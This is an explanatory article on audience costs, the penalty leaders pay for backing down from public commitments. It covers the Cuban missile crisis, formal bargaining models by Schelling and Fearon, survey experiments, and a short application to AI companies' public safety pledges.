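# Audience costs of backing down, from international crises to AI safety organizations

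## What an audience cost is

An audience cost is the penalty a leader suffers for making a public commitment and then failing to keep it, in addition to any harm from the final policy itself. Political scientists use the idea to explain why one government would believe another's threats. Leaders are more likely to keep a commitment if breaking it will hurt them, and a rival can infer this. The penalty also makes it harder to drop a commitment that turns out to have been a mistake.

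### A warning over Cuba

In the late summer of 1962 the Soviet Union was shipping arms to Fidel Castro's government in Cuba. On 4 September US President John F. Kennedy (1962), in *Statement on Cuba*, confirmed that antiaircraft missiles had arrived but reported no evidence of offensive ground-to-ground missiles. "Were it to be otherwise, the gravest issues would arise," he added. *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962*, a timeline from JFK: The Last Speech, reports that he went further at a news conference on 13 September, saying the United States "would act" if Cuba acquired the capacity for offensive action against it. A month later a U-2 spy plane photographed western Cuba, and CIA analysts found medium-range ballistic missiles in the film.

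Kennedy taped his advisers' meeting on the evening of 16 October, which is transcribed in University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked how gravely the missiles changed the strategic balance, leaving aside the administration's public statements, to which he thought it was "very hard locked on". Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, answered that the military chiefs thought the change substantial, but his own view was "Not at all." Kennedy was inclined to agree, since the Soviets could already destroy the United States from their own territory. He was troubled by the administration's warning that it would not allow the missiles. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he remarked. Now that the administration had given the warning and the missiles had arrived, he thought doing nothing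 would increase the risks.

The advisers considered a strike on the missile sites alone, a much larger air attack, an invasion, and a blockade combined with open surveillance. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval quarantine of Cuba. In his address, a copy of which is held by the CIA, he listed "my own public warnings to the Soviets" among the things the deployment had defied. The crisis ended when the Soviet Union agreed to remove the weapons. In return, the United States promised publicly to leave Castro alone and privately to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

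Kennedy's remark is good evidence that a public statement can change what a leader wants to do, but much weaker evidence about the role of voters. Kennedy did have an audience at home. Congressional elections were due in early November, and former president Dwight Eisenhower had just attacked Kennedy's foreign policy as weak, boasting that his own administration had accepted "no compromise of pledged word". But Kennedy spoke of risks, and a few minutes earlier he had worried that the Soviets would go on to squeeze the Western position in Berlin. He seems to have been thinking at that moment of a penalty that Moscow would impose.

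### Why rivals doubt words

A government has the same reason to sound determined whether it is bluffing or ready to fight, so a rival learns little from determined words alone. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) located the difficulty in threats of an act that would hurt both sides and that the speaker would have no incentive to carry out, before the event or after it. A threat to go to war over a few missiles that barely alter the military balance comes close to this. Other threats merely inform the other side of what the speaker would want to do anyway.

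Schelling's remedy was to make the threat true by changing one's own incentives. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer can swear never to go higher, but the seller knows that at $17,000 the buyer would still come out $3,000 ahead. Suppose the buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. The buyer would now lose $2,000 overall at $17,000, and would do better to walk away at any price above $16,000. If the seller can see the bet and nobody can cancel it, $16,000 is the best offer the seller will get, so the buyer gains by giving up the freedom to pay more. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling later recalled getting the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a founding book of game theory.

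Schelling pointed out a weakness in the bet. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. Schelling noted that bets with many people would be harder to undo, because of the cost of bringing them all into the negotiation. A public is roughly equivalent to a large group of creditors with whom no rival can settle privately.

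Schelling gives two examples of this. Union officials who want $2 an hour, and expect an offer of $1.60, persuade their members that the company can afford $2 and that only incompetent negotiators would return with much less. Management can then see that the officials could not accept less even if they wanted to, because they would lose control of the members or lose their posts. National representatives do something similar before an international conference when they make statements meant to turn the public against any concession. If they can arrange for critics to accuse them of appeasement over every small retreat, the other side can see that they cannot retreat.

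The tactic is dangerous for the people who use it. Both sides may commit themselves to incompatible positions at the same time, which makes agreement impossible. One side may commit to a demand that the other cannot meet. A side that decides to back down needs an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of its original commitment that even the adversary finds persuasive. Otherwise the adversary will treat the old commitment as a fraud and discount the next one.

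### From bargaining to domestic politics

Schelling did not specify who imposes the penalty. A negotiator could stake a reputation with union members, voters, other trading partners, or the adversary itself, if the two expected to meet again. Kennedy's worry about Berlin fits the last case. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, the political scientist James Fearon (1994) formally modeled crises in which a domestic audience imposes the penalty, which grows as a public confrontation goes on. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, and that democracies should therefore be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states. Schelling had remarked only that democratic and totalitarian governments might differ in their ability to bind themselves through public opinion.

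Fearon uses "audience" broadly. His historical examples, quoted in Jessica Weeks's *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), include kings, rival ministers, Senate committees and politburos as well as the newspaper-reading public. Weeks uses that breadth to argue against Fearon's conclusion about democracies. Most authoritarian rulers depend on a circle of powerful supporters, and where those supporters can remove the ruler, they can serve as an audience much as voters do. Scholars have disputed for thirty years whether either kind of audience imposes the penalty in real crises.

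### The cost as a difference

Part of that dispute comes from the difficulty of knowing what to measure. A leader who threatens war, retreats and then drops in the polls has not necessarily paid an audience cost. Some citizens may have wanted the war, or wanted the victim of an attack rescued, and would have been just as angry with a leader who had never said a word. The right comparison is with that silent leader:

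audience cost = approval of a leader who never committed and stayed out − approval of a leader who committed and backed down

Both leaders end with the same policy, so the subtraction removes displeasure with that policy. The invented figures below show why this matters. In each of two countries, the leader begins a crisis with 60% approval.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the crisis | 60% | 60% |
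| Leader says nothing and stays out | 50% | 38% |
| Leader threatens force and backs down | 36% | 36% |
| Leader fights, with or without a threat | 40% | 40% |
| Substance cost of staying out | 10 points | 22 points |
| Audience cost | 14 points | 2 points |

Someone who looked only at the leaders who backed down would see the same 24-point fall in both countries. In Country B, 22 of those points are a substance cost, a penalty for the policy finally chosen, which the leader would have lost even without promising anything. In Country A, 14 of the 24 points are lost only when the leader made a threat first. If nobody there objected to the threat itself, all 14 points are an inconsistency cost, the part of a penalty due only to the gap between words and deeds. If some citizens dislike leaders who threaten force at all, the 14 points also include a penalty for making the threat, and separating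 the two requires another comparison.

The figures also show how one penalty produces both effects described at the start. A leader in Country A who cares only about approval stays out if there has been no threat, since 50 is better than 40, but fights after making one, since 40 is better than 36. A rival who knows these numbers should believe the threat and give way, which avoids war. But if the rival does not give way, or the leader learns that the threat rested on a false report, the leader still prefers to fight a war they would have avoided before making the threat. This is called lock-in because backing down has become worse for the committed party than going ahead. The leader of Country B fights with or without a threat, since 40 is better than 38. Country B's threats are therefore fully believable, but the audience cost adds almost nothing to their credibility.

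### What the mechanism needs

For a broken commitment to bring a penalty of this kind, four things have to hold.

1. The commitment is public and clear. Schelling observed that staking a reputation requires publicity for both the opening position and the final outcome. Clarity is a matter of degree. Kennedy's phrase of 4 September, "the gravest issues would arise", named no action whatever, and even "would act" left room to count a quarantine as keeping the promise. Vagueness of this sort makes retreat cheaper, and for that reason it gives a rival less to believe.

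2. An audience notices the breach. Nobody could hold the promise about the missiles in Turkey against Kennedy while it stayed secret. A breach can also hide in plain sight. In Schelling's wage example, an employer who replaces part of the raise with fringe benefits that have no clear money value makes it hard for union members to tell whether their officials got the $2.

3. The audience minds the breach apart from the policy. Weeks puts it as a comparison: people must think it worse to back down after a threat than to concede without having made one. One reason they might, on Weeks's account, is that a leader caught bluffing bargains less effectively afterwards, so that the country gains by finding a new one. In the table, this condition holds in Country A and barely holds in Country B.

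4. The audience can punish. Weeks treats this as a problem of coordination, because a person who moves against a leader alone is likely to suffer for it. Elections and free speech largely solve the problem for voters. The Soviet officials who removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 solved it by making sure of the secret police and of majorities in the party's ruling bodies before they acted. Under Stalin, who controlled the secret police personally, disapproval among officials had nowhere to go.

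These conditions are enough to create the penalty, but they do not make a threat believable. The rival must also see the penalty coming, which Weeks counts as a separate requirement, and must see it in time to change course. Otherwise the leader is bound by the threat but gains no leverage from it. Something like this happened over Cuba. Bundy told the meeting on 16 October that the Soviets had in all probability decided to send the missiles before Kennedy issued any warning, and Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, added that they had not changed the decision afterwards. According to JFK: The Last Speech, the Soviets sped up deliveries after Khrushchev learned in early September that the Americans had found the antiaircraft missiles. Schelling had explained six years earlier that a threat against someone who is already committed cannot deter and can only make the mutual damage certain.

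### Companies, advocates and funders

AI organizations now make similar public commitments. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build and sell large AI models. Advocacy groups campaign for laws or a halt to limit the dangers of those models, and funders, including foundations and individual donors, pay for advocacy and safety research. Some companies have made if-then commitments, which are pledges to apply stated safeguards, or to pause, if an AI model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic first issued one such set of commitments, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Like Kennedy's warning, such a pledge is a promise to respond to an event that has not happened yet, and the response would be expensive. A company that pauses gives up revenue and lets competitors catch up or pull ahead, so outsiders have the same reason to doubt its pledge that governments have to doubt each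 other's threats. Companies and foundations don't face voters, but staff can resign, donors can stop giving, allies can keep their distance and critics can publicize the breach. If these audiences notice a reversal, object to it and act on it, their reaction could make an organization's promises more credible. It could also hold the organization to a safeguard or capability threshold that its own researchers have come to think was wrong.

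## Formal models of how public threats become credible

Fearon modeled the argument about domestic audiences as a game between two leaders who want the same prize, such as a strip of territory. Each leader knows how much the other would suffer at home for retreating, but not how badly the other wants to avoid a war.

### A war of attrition

The game is a war of attrition, meaning that each side waits for the other to give up. At every moment both leaders choose whether to attack, back down or escalate. Attacking starts a war, which costs each side something. Backing down gives the rival the prize and brings the audience cost. Escalating just means holding the position in public a little longer. It is free at the time, but it makes a later retreat more expensive. Özyurt (2014), restating the game in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, writes the penalty in its simplest form:

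audience cost of backing down at time t = c × t

Here t is the time since the dispute became public, and c is the rate at which the penalty grows. The cost of fighting, w, stays constant, so the penalty overtakes it at time w/c, the moment of lock-in.

Suppose first that neither leader has secrets from the other. In two hypothetical countries, North and South, both leaders know that each side would lose 4 in a war. The penalty for retreating grows by 2 a week in North and by 1 a week in South, so it reaches 4 after two weeks in North and after four weeks in South. Past that point, a leader would rather fight than retreat. South's leader knows from the first day that North will not retreat after two weeks. Waiting that long would only add a penalty to the loss of the prize, so South gives way at once.

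In Fearon's version, each leader knows their own cost of war but not the other's. In this example, the prize is worth 8, each leader's cost of war is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 5, and the penalties grow at the same speeds as before. The game then has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither leader could improve on alone) in which any leader who backs down does so within two weeks.

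| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Audience cost after two weeks | 4 | 2 |
| Leaders who never retreat | those with a war cost below 4 (80%) | those with a war cost below 2 (40%) |
| Chance of conceding at once | 0% | 40% |
| Chance of conceding later, within the two weeks | 20% | 20% |

A leader whose cost of war is 3 acts differently in North and South, which differ only in their audiences. In North, the leader holds out to the end and then fights, because retreating would by then cost 4. In South, the leader gives up, because retreating never costs more than 2.

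The standoff also reveals information that words could not. At the start, North's leader sees a 40% chance that South will never retreat. If South does not concede immediately, that chance rises to 67% (40/60), because the 40% chance of an immediate concession has been ruled out. If South still has not conceded after two weeks, North's leader is certain that it never will. In Fearon's model, this is how leaders learn whether the other side really prefers war to a settlement, and therefore whether an attack makes sense.

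The example bears out Fearon's prediction about the side with the stronger audience. A more surprising prediction is that military strength and interest in the prize, as far as both sides can observe them, have no direct effect on which side backs down once a crisis begins. Suppose everyone knew that South had a weak army, so that more of its leaders feared war. More of them would concede at the start. Those who continued would be unusually willing to fight, and which side was more likely to retreat would then depend on how fast each side's penalty for backing down grew relative to the other's. In this model, a strong army matters mostly for keeping disputes from becoming public contests.

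Penalties that grow faster also shorten crises, since leaders need fewer steps to show that they mean their threats. Özyurt repeats Fearon's inference that crises between two democracies should involve less escalation than those between two authoritarian states.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Audience costs are one way to make a signal costly. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) contrasts two kinds of costly signal. A leader can tie hands by making a statement that costs nothing now but will be costly to retract, or sink costs by spending money up front, for instance on mobilizing troops, that cannot be recovered whatever happens next.

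The two work differently, as Slantchev (2014) shows with a numerical game in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*. A challenger gains 10 if the defender gives way and loses 10 if it capitulates. In a war, a tough challenger loses 1 and a weak one loses 12, and the defender cannot tell which kind it faces. If escalation itself costs the tough challenger 5 and the weak one 11, a weak challenger never escalates, because it would end up 1 point worse off than if it had done nothing, even if the defender gave way. The defender can therefore infer that any challenger that escalates is tough, so it gives way and no war occurs.

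That result requires a mobilization that costs weak challengers more than the prize is worth and tough challengers less. If escalation costs weak challengers only 7, some bluffing returns. The sunk cost still makes war less likely, because the defender resists 15% of challenges instead of the half it would resist if escalation were free. If 40% of challengers are tough, the chance of war falls from 20% to 6%.

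In both versions, a weak challenger who meets resistance still capitulates. The money is gone whether it fights or retreats, so it doesn't affect that choice. Tying hands does. In Slantchev's example, the challenger publicly promises not to back down, which raises its loss from capitulating to 16. A weak challenger would then rather fight and lose 12. The defender would lose 12 by resisting a weak challenger, 15 by resisting a tough one, and only 10 by conceding, so it concedes to both without learning which it faces.

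A weak challenger can therefore win by tying its hands where sinking costs would have gained it nothing. But tying its hands also carries a risk that sinking costs does not. If the defender misreads the situation and resists, the weak challenger goes to war, whereas it would have backed down if it had not made the public threat.

Fearon found that leaders never bluff in equilibrium with either kind of signal. Roughly, this is because leaders can choose how large a signal to send. If bluffers were willing to send a small one, leaders who meant it would send a larger one to distinguish themselves, and rivals would learn to ignore the small one. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, showed that bluffing becomes possible again when one action combines the two mechanisms. Mobilizing troops does this because it costs money whatever happens and also makes fighting more attractive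 by improving the odds of winning.

### How large a penalty deters a bluff

In this example with invented figures, a leader cannot choose the size of the penalty, a, for backing down. Making no threat is worth 0, and a threat is worth 10 if the target concedes. If the target resists, the leader must either back down, which is worth −a, or fight, which is worth +2 to a resolved leader and −4 to an unresolved one.

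A resolved leader always gains from a threat, since even the war is worth 2. The unresolved leader has to consider the chance of concession, p. With a = 2, this leader would back down if the target resisted, because losing 2 is better than losing 4. The threat is a bluff, and it pays on average only if

10p − 2(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 1/6

With a = 5, backing down has become worse than war. The unresolved leader would now fight if the target resisted, so the calculation uses the cost of war in place of the audience cost:

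10p − 4(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 4/14

| Audience cost (a) | What the unresolved leader does if the target resists | Chance of concession needed to make a threat worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | backs down | any chance at all |
| 2 | backs down | above 17% |
| 4 | indifferent | above 29% |
| 5 | fights | above 29% |
| 20 | fights | above 29% |

Raising the audience cost a deters more threats by this unresolved leader until a reaches 4, the leader's cost of war. Raising it further deters no more threats, because the leader no longer expects to incur the audience cost.

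Suppose that a quarter of targets would give in to a credible threat and the rest would fight regardless. At a = 5 an unresolved leader stays silent, because the 25% chance of a concession is below the 29% needed to make a threat worthwhile. The audience cost thus filters out unresolved leaders, and targets are right to believe every threat they receive. At a = 2 the same 25% chance would be worth taking, so unresolved leaders would make threats too and targets would have reason to doubt them. If targets became more willing to concede, so that p rose above 29%, unresolved leaders would threaten even at a = 5. Targets should still believe them, but only because these leaders have committed themselves to a war they would otherwise avoid.

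### Two more kinds of costly signal

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands are two of four mechanisms. A sunk cost comes before the outcome and does not depend on what the leader does later, while a tied-hands cost comes afterwards and depends entirely on what the leader does. Timing and dependence on the leader's later actions are separate properties, so they can combine in two other ways.

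| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Does carrying out the threat reduce it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | now | no | building a base in an ally's country |
| Installment | later | no | maintaining that base year after year |
| Reducible | now | yes | buying weapons that a war would require anyway |
| Tied-hands | later | yes, to zero | a public promise that voters will punish the leader for breaking |

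Installment costs have a weakness that sunk costs lack, because a government may stop paying them and a rival has to judge whether it will continue. Quek suggests that a government might need to tie its hands in some other way before rivals believe it will keep paying. Reducible costs work by reducing what a government would lose by going to war. Building bomb shelters in advance does this, even if the shelters do nothing to help the government win.

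Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's blockade carried installment costs, since Robert Kennedy thought it might last for months. The president also evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, which Quek classes as a reducible cost. Just before Khrushchev proposed a settlement in his letter of 26 October, he received intelligence that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. He also received reports that American forces had gone on higher alert and that an invasion might be close. President Kennedy's public warnings may have contributed to Khrushchev's proposal, but it is hard to say how much because so many signals arrived together.

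Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Quek varied the kind of cost X had taken on and set its size at 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. A cost of 10 made the threat more believable for all four kinds, but a cost of 2 did so only when it was reducible.

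This is odd, because Quek's reducible and tied-hands conditions are nearly equivalent. In the reducible condition, X has already paid 2 and gets it back if it carries out the threat. In the tied-hands condition, X pays 2 only if it fails to carry out the threat. Either way, backing down leaves X 2 worse off than following through. Participants seem to have put more trust in a payment already made than in a future penalty, which the simple models do not predict. They also had an easier task than a foreign government would, since they knew the exact size of the penalty and had no reason to doubt that somebody would impose it.

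### Why an audience would punish

All of these models assume that the audience will punish a retreat, though it is not obvious why it should. Bluffing sometimes works, and a country might do well to have a leader who tries it. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz raised this objection, noting that poker players do not regard every bluff as a mistake.

*International Crises and Domestic Politics* (Smith 1998) argues that voters use crises to judge a leader's competence, which they cannot observe directly but which affects how crises turn out. In Smith's equilibrium, only the least competent leaders make promises they then break, so a broken promise is evidence of incompetence. Suppose half of all leaders are competent, and that competent leaders break 10% of their promises while the others break 40%. After one broken promise, the chance that the leader is competent falls from 50% to 20%.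 An untried challenger is then the better choice, even for voters who are glad to have avoided the war.

The argument is somewhat circular. Voters punish broken promises because they take them as a sign of incompetence, but competent leaders avoid breaking promises partly because voters would punish them. If voters came to expect competent leaders to bluff as often as incompetent ones, they would learn nothing about a leader's competence from a failed bluff and would have no reason to punish it.

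In *Honest Threats*, Guisinger and Smith (2002) argue that the penalty for backing down comes in future crises. Other governments believe a country or a leader only as long as the record is clean, so leaders keep their word now to be believed later. In the bluffing example, an unresolved leader would fight a war costing 4 if being believed in later disputes were worth more than 4. This mechanism does not require voters. Weeks's reason for voters to remove a leader who backs down, that a new leader would bargain better, applies only if the damaged reputation belongs to the leader personally. If it belongs to the country, a new leader inherits it, and removing the old one achieves little.

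In *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, Ashworth and Ramsay (2019) asked which rule for keeping or dismissing leaders would serve citizens best if they could set it in advance. The citizens in their model care only about territory and the costs of war, not about consistency. Their leader privately learns the odds of winning a war and decides whether to demand more territory. The foreign government then either proposes a division or goes to war, and the leader accepts the division or fights.

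Ashworth and Ramsay found that citizens should always treat a leader who starts a crisis and then settles worse than one who never started it. The foreign government cannot see the leader's odds of winning a war, so it bases its offer on the least confident leader who would have started a crisis. Suppose the country already holds half the territory and a war would cost the foreign government the equivalent of 10% of it. If leaders start crises whenever their odds are at least 40%, the foreign government offers 50%, which the country already holds. If only leaders with odds of at least 60% start crises, it offers 70%.

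Citizens therefore want to discourage leaders with poor odds, and they do so by making leaders who settle less likely to stay in office. The model assumes that a leader values certain re-election as much as the whole territory. Under that assumption, a leader in this example who settles must be 20 percentage points less likely to stay in office than one who had kept quiet, even though the settlement brought home an extra fifth of the territory.

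Ashworth and Ramsay find that citizens should treat a leader worse for settling than for going to war only under some conditions, which depend on the status quo and the costs of fighting. Their result therefore gives only conditional support to Fearon's penalty, which made retreat worse than war.

Their result also depends on citizens sticking to the rule. Once a favorable settlement is signed, citizens gain nothing more by dismissing the leader who obtained it, and they might well change their minds. Smith's model avoids this problem because voters remove a leader only when they expect the replacement to be better.

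### When commitments backfire

Both sides can become locked in. In the North and South example, 80% of North's leaders and 40% of South's never retreat, so 32% of these crises end in war. On the first day, all of those leaders would have preferred retreating without penalty to a certain war. They held out because the other side might give way, and by the time they knew it would not, retreating was worse for them than fighting.

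The example treats a crisis as a single event, but real disputes recur. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) estimate audience costs from crisis data and point out that this recurrence affects the decision to back down. A leader may accept a large penalty for retreating if the peace that follows looks likely to last.

In Fearon's model, leaders fight because each is uncertain about the other. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2009), in *Public Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, showed that public commitments can cause war even when neither side has private information. In their model, a leader uses a public demand as leverage, much as Schelling's house buyer used the bet, and war can result when both leaders do this.

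In a simplified version with invented figures, two leaders are dividing 100, and a war would leave each with 30. If neither makes a public demand, they take 50 each. If one publicly demands 60, the other concedes it and keeps 40. If both demand 60, at least one must accept less and incur an audience cost.

- With an audience cost of 8, two committed leaders still split the prize evenly, and each ends up with 42. Each would have got only 40 by staying quiet while the other made a demand, and 60 by being the only one to make it. Making the demand is therefore the better choice whatever the other does, and both finish below the 50 they could have had.
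- With an audience cost of 25, an even split would leave each with 25, which is worse than war. Two committed leaders fight. Each would like to be the only one to commit, and if they must decide at the same moment, the balanced outcome is for each to commit half the time. They then go to war in a quarter of disputes, and each averages 45.

In both cases the leaders would gain by agreeing to say nothing in public. Tarar and Leventoğlu take this as a reason for secret negotiations.

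A further result concerns leaders who are good at generating audience costs. In Fearon's model this ability always helps. Özyurt found that it can hurt, after changing one assumption. Fearon's leaders hold out to the end only if war would cost them less than retreat, so a faster-growing penalty itself produces more leaders who never give way. Özyurt adds some leaders who would never back down whatever the costs, for instance because they are convinced that nobody at home would ratify a concession. If a share z of leaders in each country are stubborn in this sense, the prize is worth v and a war costs w, then the country whose penalty grows faster has the advantage only when

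v/w > z/(1 − z)

Otherwise the advantage passes to the other country. Suppose the prize is worth 4, a war costs 8, and the penalty again grows by 2 a week in North and 1 in South. If 10% of leaders are stubborn, the condition holds. North locks in after four weeks, and because South's leaders can foresee this, South concedes at once in 70% of crises. If 40% are stubborn, the condition fails. North then concedes at once in 30% of crises, and South never does.

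The reversal happens because waiting hurts North more. A flexible leader in North will keep waiting only if South seems likely to give up soon. In equilibrium, South's flexible leaders give up faster, so if South is still holding out, it is more likely to be stubborn. When many leaders are stubborn to begin with, North becomes certain after only three weeks that South will never retreat, a week before North's own lock-in would have forced South to give way.

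Özyurt attributes the harm to how fast the penalty grows. If the penalty grows at the same rate in both countries, the side with the larger initial penalty always has the advantage. A leader might therefore gain from a commitment that carried a large penalty from the outset, but lose if the penalty grew quickly as newspapers and opponents took up the commitment.

Özyurt offers this as one reason leaders seem to use public threats selectively. George H. W. Bush threatened Saddam Hussein explicitly over Kuwait in 1990, but he and Bill Clinton both stayed vague about Bosnia. Britain made only mild threats to Iran in the Abadan crisis of 1951 and serious ones to Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982. These contrasts fit the model, which predicts that fast-growing audience costs do more harm when the prize is worth little. But they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that leaders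 make stronger threats over things they are more willing to fight for.

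## Survey experiments on leaders who back down

Audience costs are hard to measure in real crises because leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down try to avoid it, either by making no public threats or by carrying out the threats they make. Historians therefore rarely see the heaviest penalties. Political scientists call this the selection problem.

Suppose a hundred leaders have made threats that their rivals ignored. Half would lose 30 points of approval by backing down and the other half would lose 5, while any of them would lose 15 by fighting. The first half therefore fight, and the second half back down. Someone who studied every retreat would put the audience cost at 5 points, although the average for all hundred leaders is 17.5. Successful threats also distort the record. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) point out in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* that a rival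 who expects a leader's public to punish a retreat is more likely to concede before a crisis begins, so the leader never has to back down.

In a survey experiment, researchers write several versions of a story about a crisis, give each respondent one version at random, and ask whether they approve of how the leader behaved. Because assignment is random, respondents who read about a retreat should resemble those who read about a leader who stayed out. If approval differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the story. Since the researchers decide what the leader does, they can measure penalties that a real leader would have taken care to avoid.

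### The penalty for an empty threat

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of this kind. A national sample of American adults read that one country had sent its military to take over another. In one version, the US president said that the United States would stay out. In the others, the president threatened to push the invaders back if the attack continued. The attack continued, and the president let it succeed. In some versions with a threat, the president also displayed force or made limited use of it before backing down. Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, motives and military strength, and the American interests at stake, so that the result would not depend on the details of one crisis.

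Presidents who made an empty threat did 16 percentage points worse than presidents who had said they would stay out. The penalty appeared throughout the population and was largest among politically active citizens, who have the most influence over policy.

The results on escalation fit the theory less well. Leaders faced a larger penalty for backing down once American forces had begun fighting, but a display of force before any fighting did not raise the penalty above that for backing down from a verbal threat. In Fearon's model, leaders reveal their resolve as the penalty grows. If it grows only after fighting starts, they cannot reveal their resolve gradually while war is still avoidable.

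In *Backing Out or Backing In*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) kept Tomz's story and most of its wording but added presidents who promised to stay out of a conflict and then went in. They call this "backing in", as opposed to "backing out" of a threat. Abraham Lincoln backed in when he promised in his first inaugural address, in 1861, not to invade the Southern states, then had an army fighting in Virginia by July. In the summer of 2014, Levy and colleagues recruited 2,226 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them into six groups. Four of the groups each read about a different combination of what the president said and what he did, and the table shows the share of each group who approved of him.

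| | President does not send forces | President sends forces |
|---|---|---|
| Said the United States would stay out | 51% | 41% |
| Threatened to intervene | 29% | 53% |

The two presidents in the left-hand column end with the same policy, so the audience cost of backing out is

51 − 29 = 22 points

with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 30. The right-hand column gives the cost of backing in:

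53 − 41 = 12 points

with an interval from 4 to 19. The gap between the two penalties is also larger than chance would readily explain.

These figures also show lock-in. Facing the same invasion, a president who cared only about approval would stay out after promising to stay out (51% approval, versus 41% for fighting) but would fight after threatening to (53%, versus 29% for staying out). Respondents never learned whether the intervention succeeded or how many soldiers died, so the 53% is approval for having sent the troops. A long or losing war might bring it well below 29%.

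Tomz and Levy also both used as their baseline a president who had promised to stay out and did so, rather than one who had said nothing. If people reward a kept promise, a silent president would have scored below 51%, and the 22-point gap overstates the cost of backing down.

The basic penalty for backing down also appears outside the United States. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, repeated four well-known experiments, including one on audience costs, in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. They found that the results generalized well. In Brazil, the audience cost experiment had 2,004 participants, and the estimated effect reported in the study's supplement was more than ten times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. All seven countries are democracies,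 but Takei and colleagues cite experiments in China and Russia that suggest audience costs exist there too.

### What people object to

In *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016), Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argued that when a leader makes an empty threat, some of the apparent punishment for inconsistency is a belligerence cost, a penalty for having threatened force at all. They added a group who read about a president who carried out the threat. That president was belligerent but consistent, so comparing this group with the others helps to separate the two costs. They concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the mix of motives depends on whom a leader answers to, since hawks tend to object to the retreat and doves to the threat.

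One difficulty with this approach is that a president who carries out a threat has also started a war, which people may like or dislike for its own sake. Levy's four groups allow a cleaner separation. Suppose that threatening force costs b points, that breaking one's word costs i points in either direction, and that the two penalties simply add up. Among presidents who don't send forces, the one who made a threat pays both penalties and the one who promised to stay out pays neither:

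i + b = 22

Among presidents who do send forces, the one who had promised to stay out pays i and the one who had made a threat pays b:

i − b = 12

This gives an inconsistency cost of 17 points and a belligerence cost of 5, so inconsistency accounts for about three-quarters of the penalty for an empty threat. The confidence intervals are wide, so the true split could be quite different, and people may object more to one kind of broken promise than the other.

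Levy and colleagues suggest two reasons why they might not. The threat specified what would trigger American action, which made the breach easy to recognize, whereas respondents may have understood the promise to stay out as applying only for the time being. People also seem to assume that a president who changes course toward war has learned something new. Among respondents given no explanation for the change, the share who thought new information had likely prompted it was 8 points higher for backing in than for backing out.

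*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022) repeated the experiment in July and August 2021 and again found a penalty for backing out, but not for backing in. Citizens were no less supportive of a president who intervened after promising not to than of one who had behaved consistently. In the arithmetic above, that would make i and b equal, so dislike of threats would account for half the penalty for backing out. The paper concludes that researchers may have overstated the importance of inconsistency, or that it matters only at some times or in some contexts. Both experiments support the finding that people punish backing out more than backing in, but there is much weaker support for the claim that they punish inconsistency itself, in either direction.

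In *Trade Rage*, Casler and Clark (2021) described to Americans a president who faced a trade deficit with another country and either left policy alone, threatened tariffs and backed down, or threatened tariffs and imposed them. Respondents disapproved of the threat but generally supported backing down from it. A leader who has threatened something unpopular may therefore gain by breaking the commitment, and a rival who knows this has little reason to believe the threat.

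People may also take a failed threat as a sign that the president is incompetent. When Tomz asked respondents why they disapproved, 72% answered that the president had said one thing and done another. The figure falls to 61% after excluding those who thought the president incompetent for misreading the situation. Most of the respondents who gave reasons worried about the country's reputation for resolve, and a minority simply valued honesty.

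Levy and colleagues asked separately about competence, reputation and credibility. Backing out raised the share of people who called the president incompetent by more than 30 points, and had similarly large effects on the shares who thought that the country's reputation had suffered and that other countries would be less likely to believe future American promises. Backing in did as much harm to the credibility of future promises, but it raised the share who called the president incompetent by only 8 points and had little effect on perceived reputation. Respondents thus thought that both presidents had made American promises less believable, but were more forgiving of the one who seemed competent. This evidence is only suggestive, because the questions overlap and people who already disliked a president may have answered all of them negatively.

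In *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs* (2019), Nomikos and Sambanis argue that audiences punish leaders who back down mainly for seeming incompetent. They say earlier experiments mixed this penalty with the penalties for inconsistency and belligerence. In *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019), one of them concludes that existing research overestimates audience costs for this reason.

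That conclusion depends on what counts as an audience cost. If voters remove a leader because a failed threat exposed poor judgment, as in Smith's model, the leader still has a reason to avoid empty threats, and a rival can take that reason into account. The voters' motive matters more to a leader who wants to escape the penalty, because a good explanation can show that a retreat was competent but cannot make it consistent with the threat.

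### Retreats with an explanation

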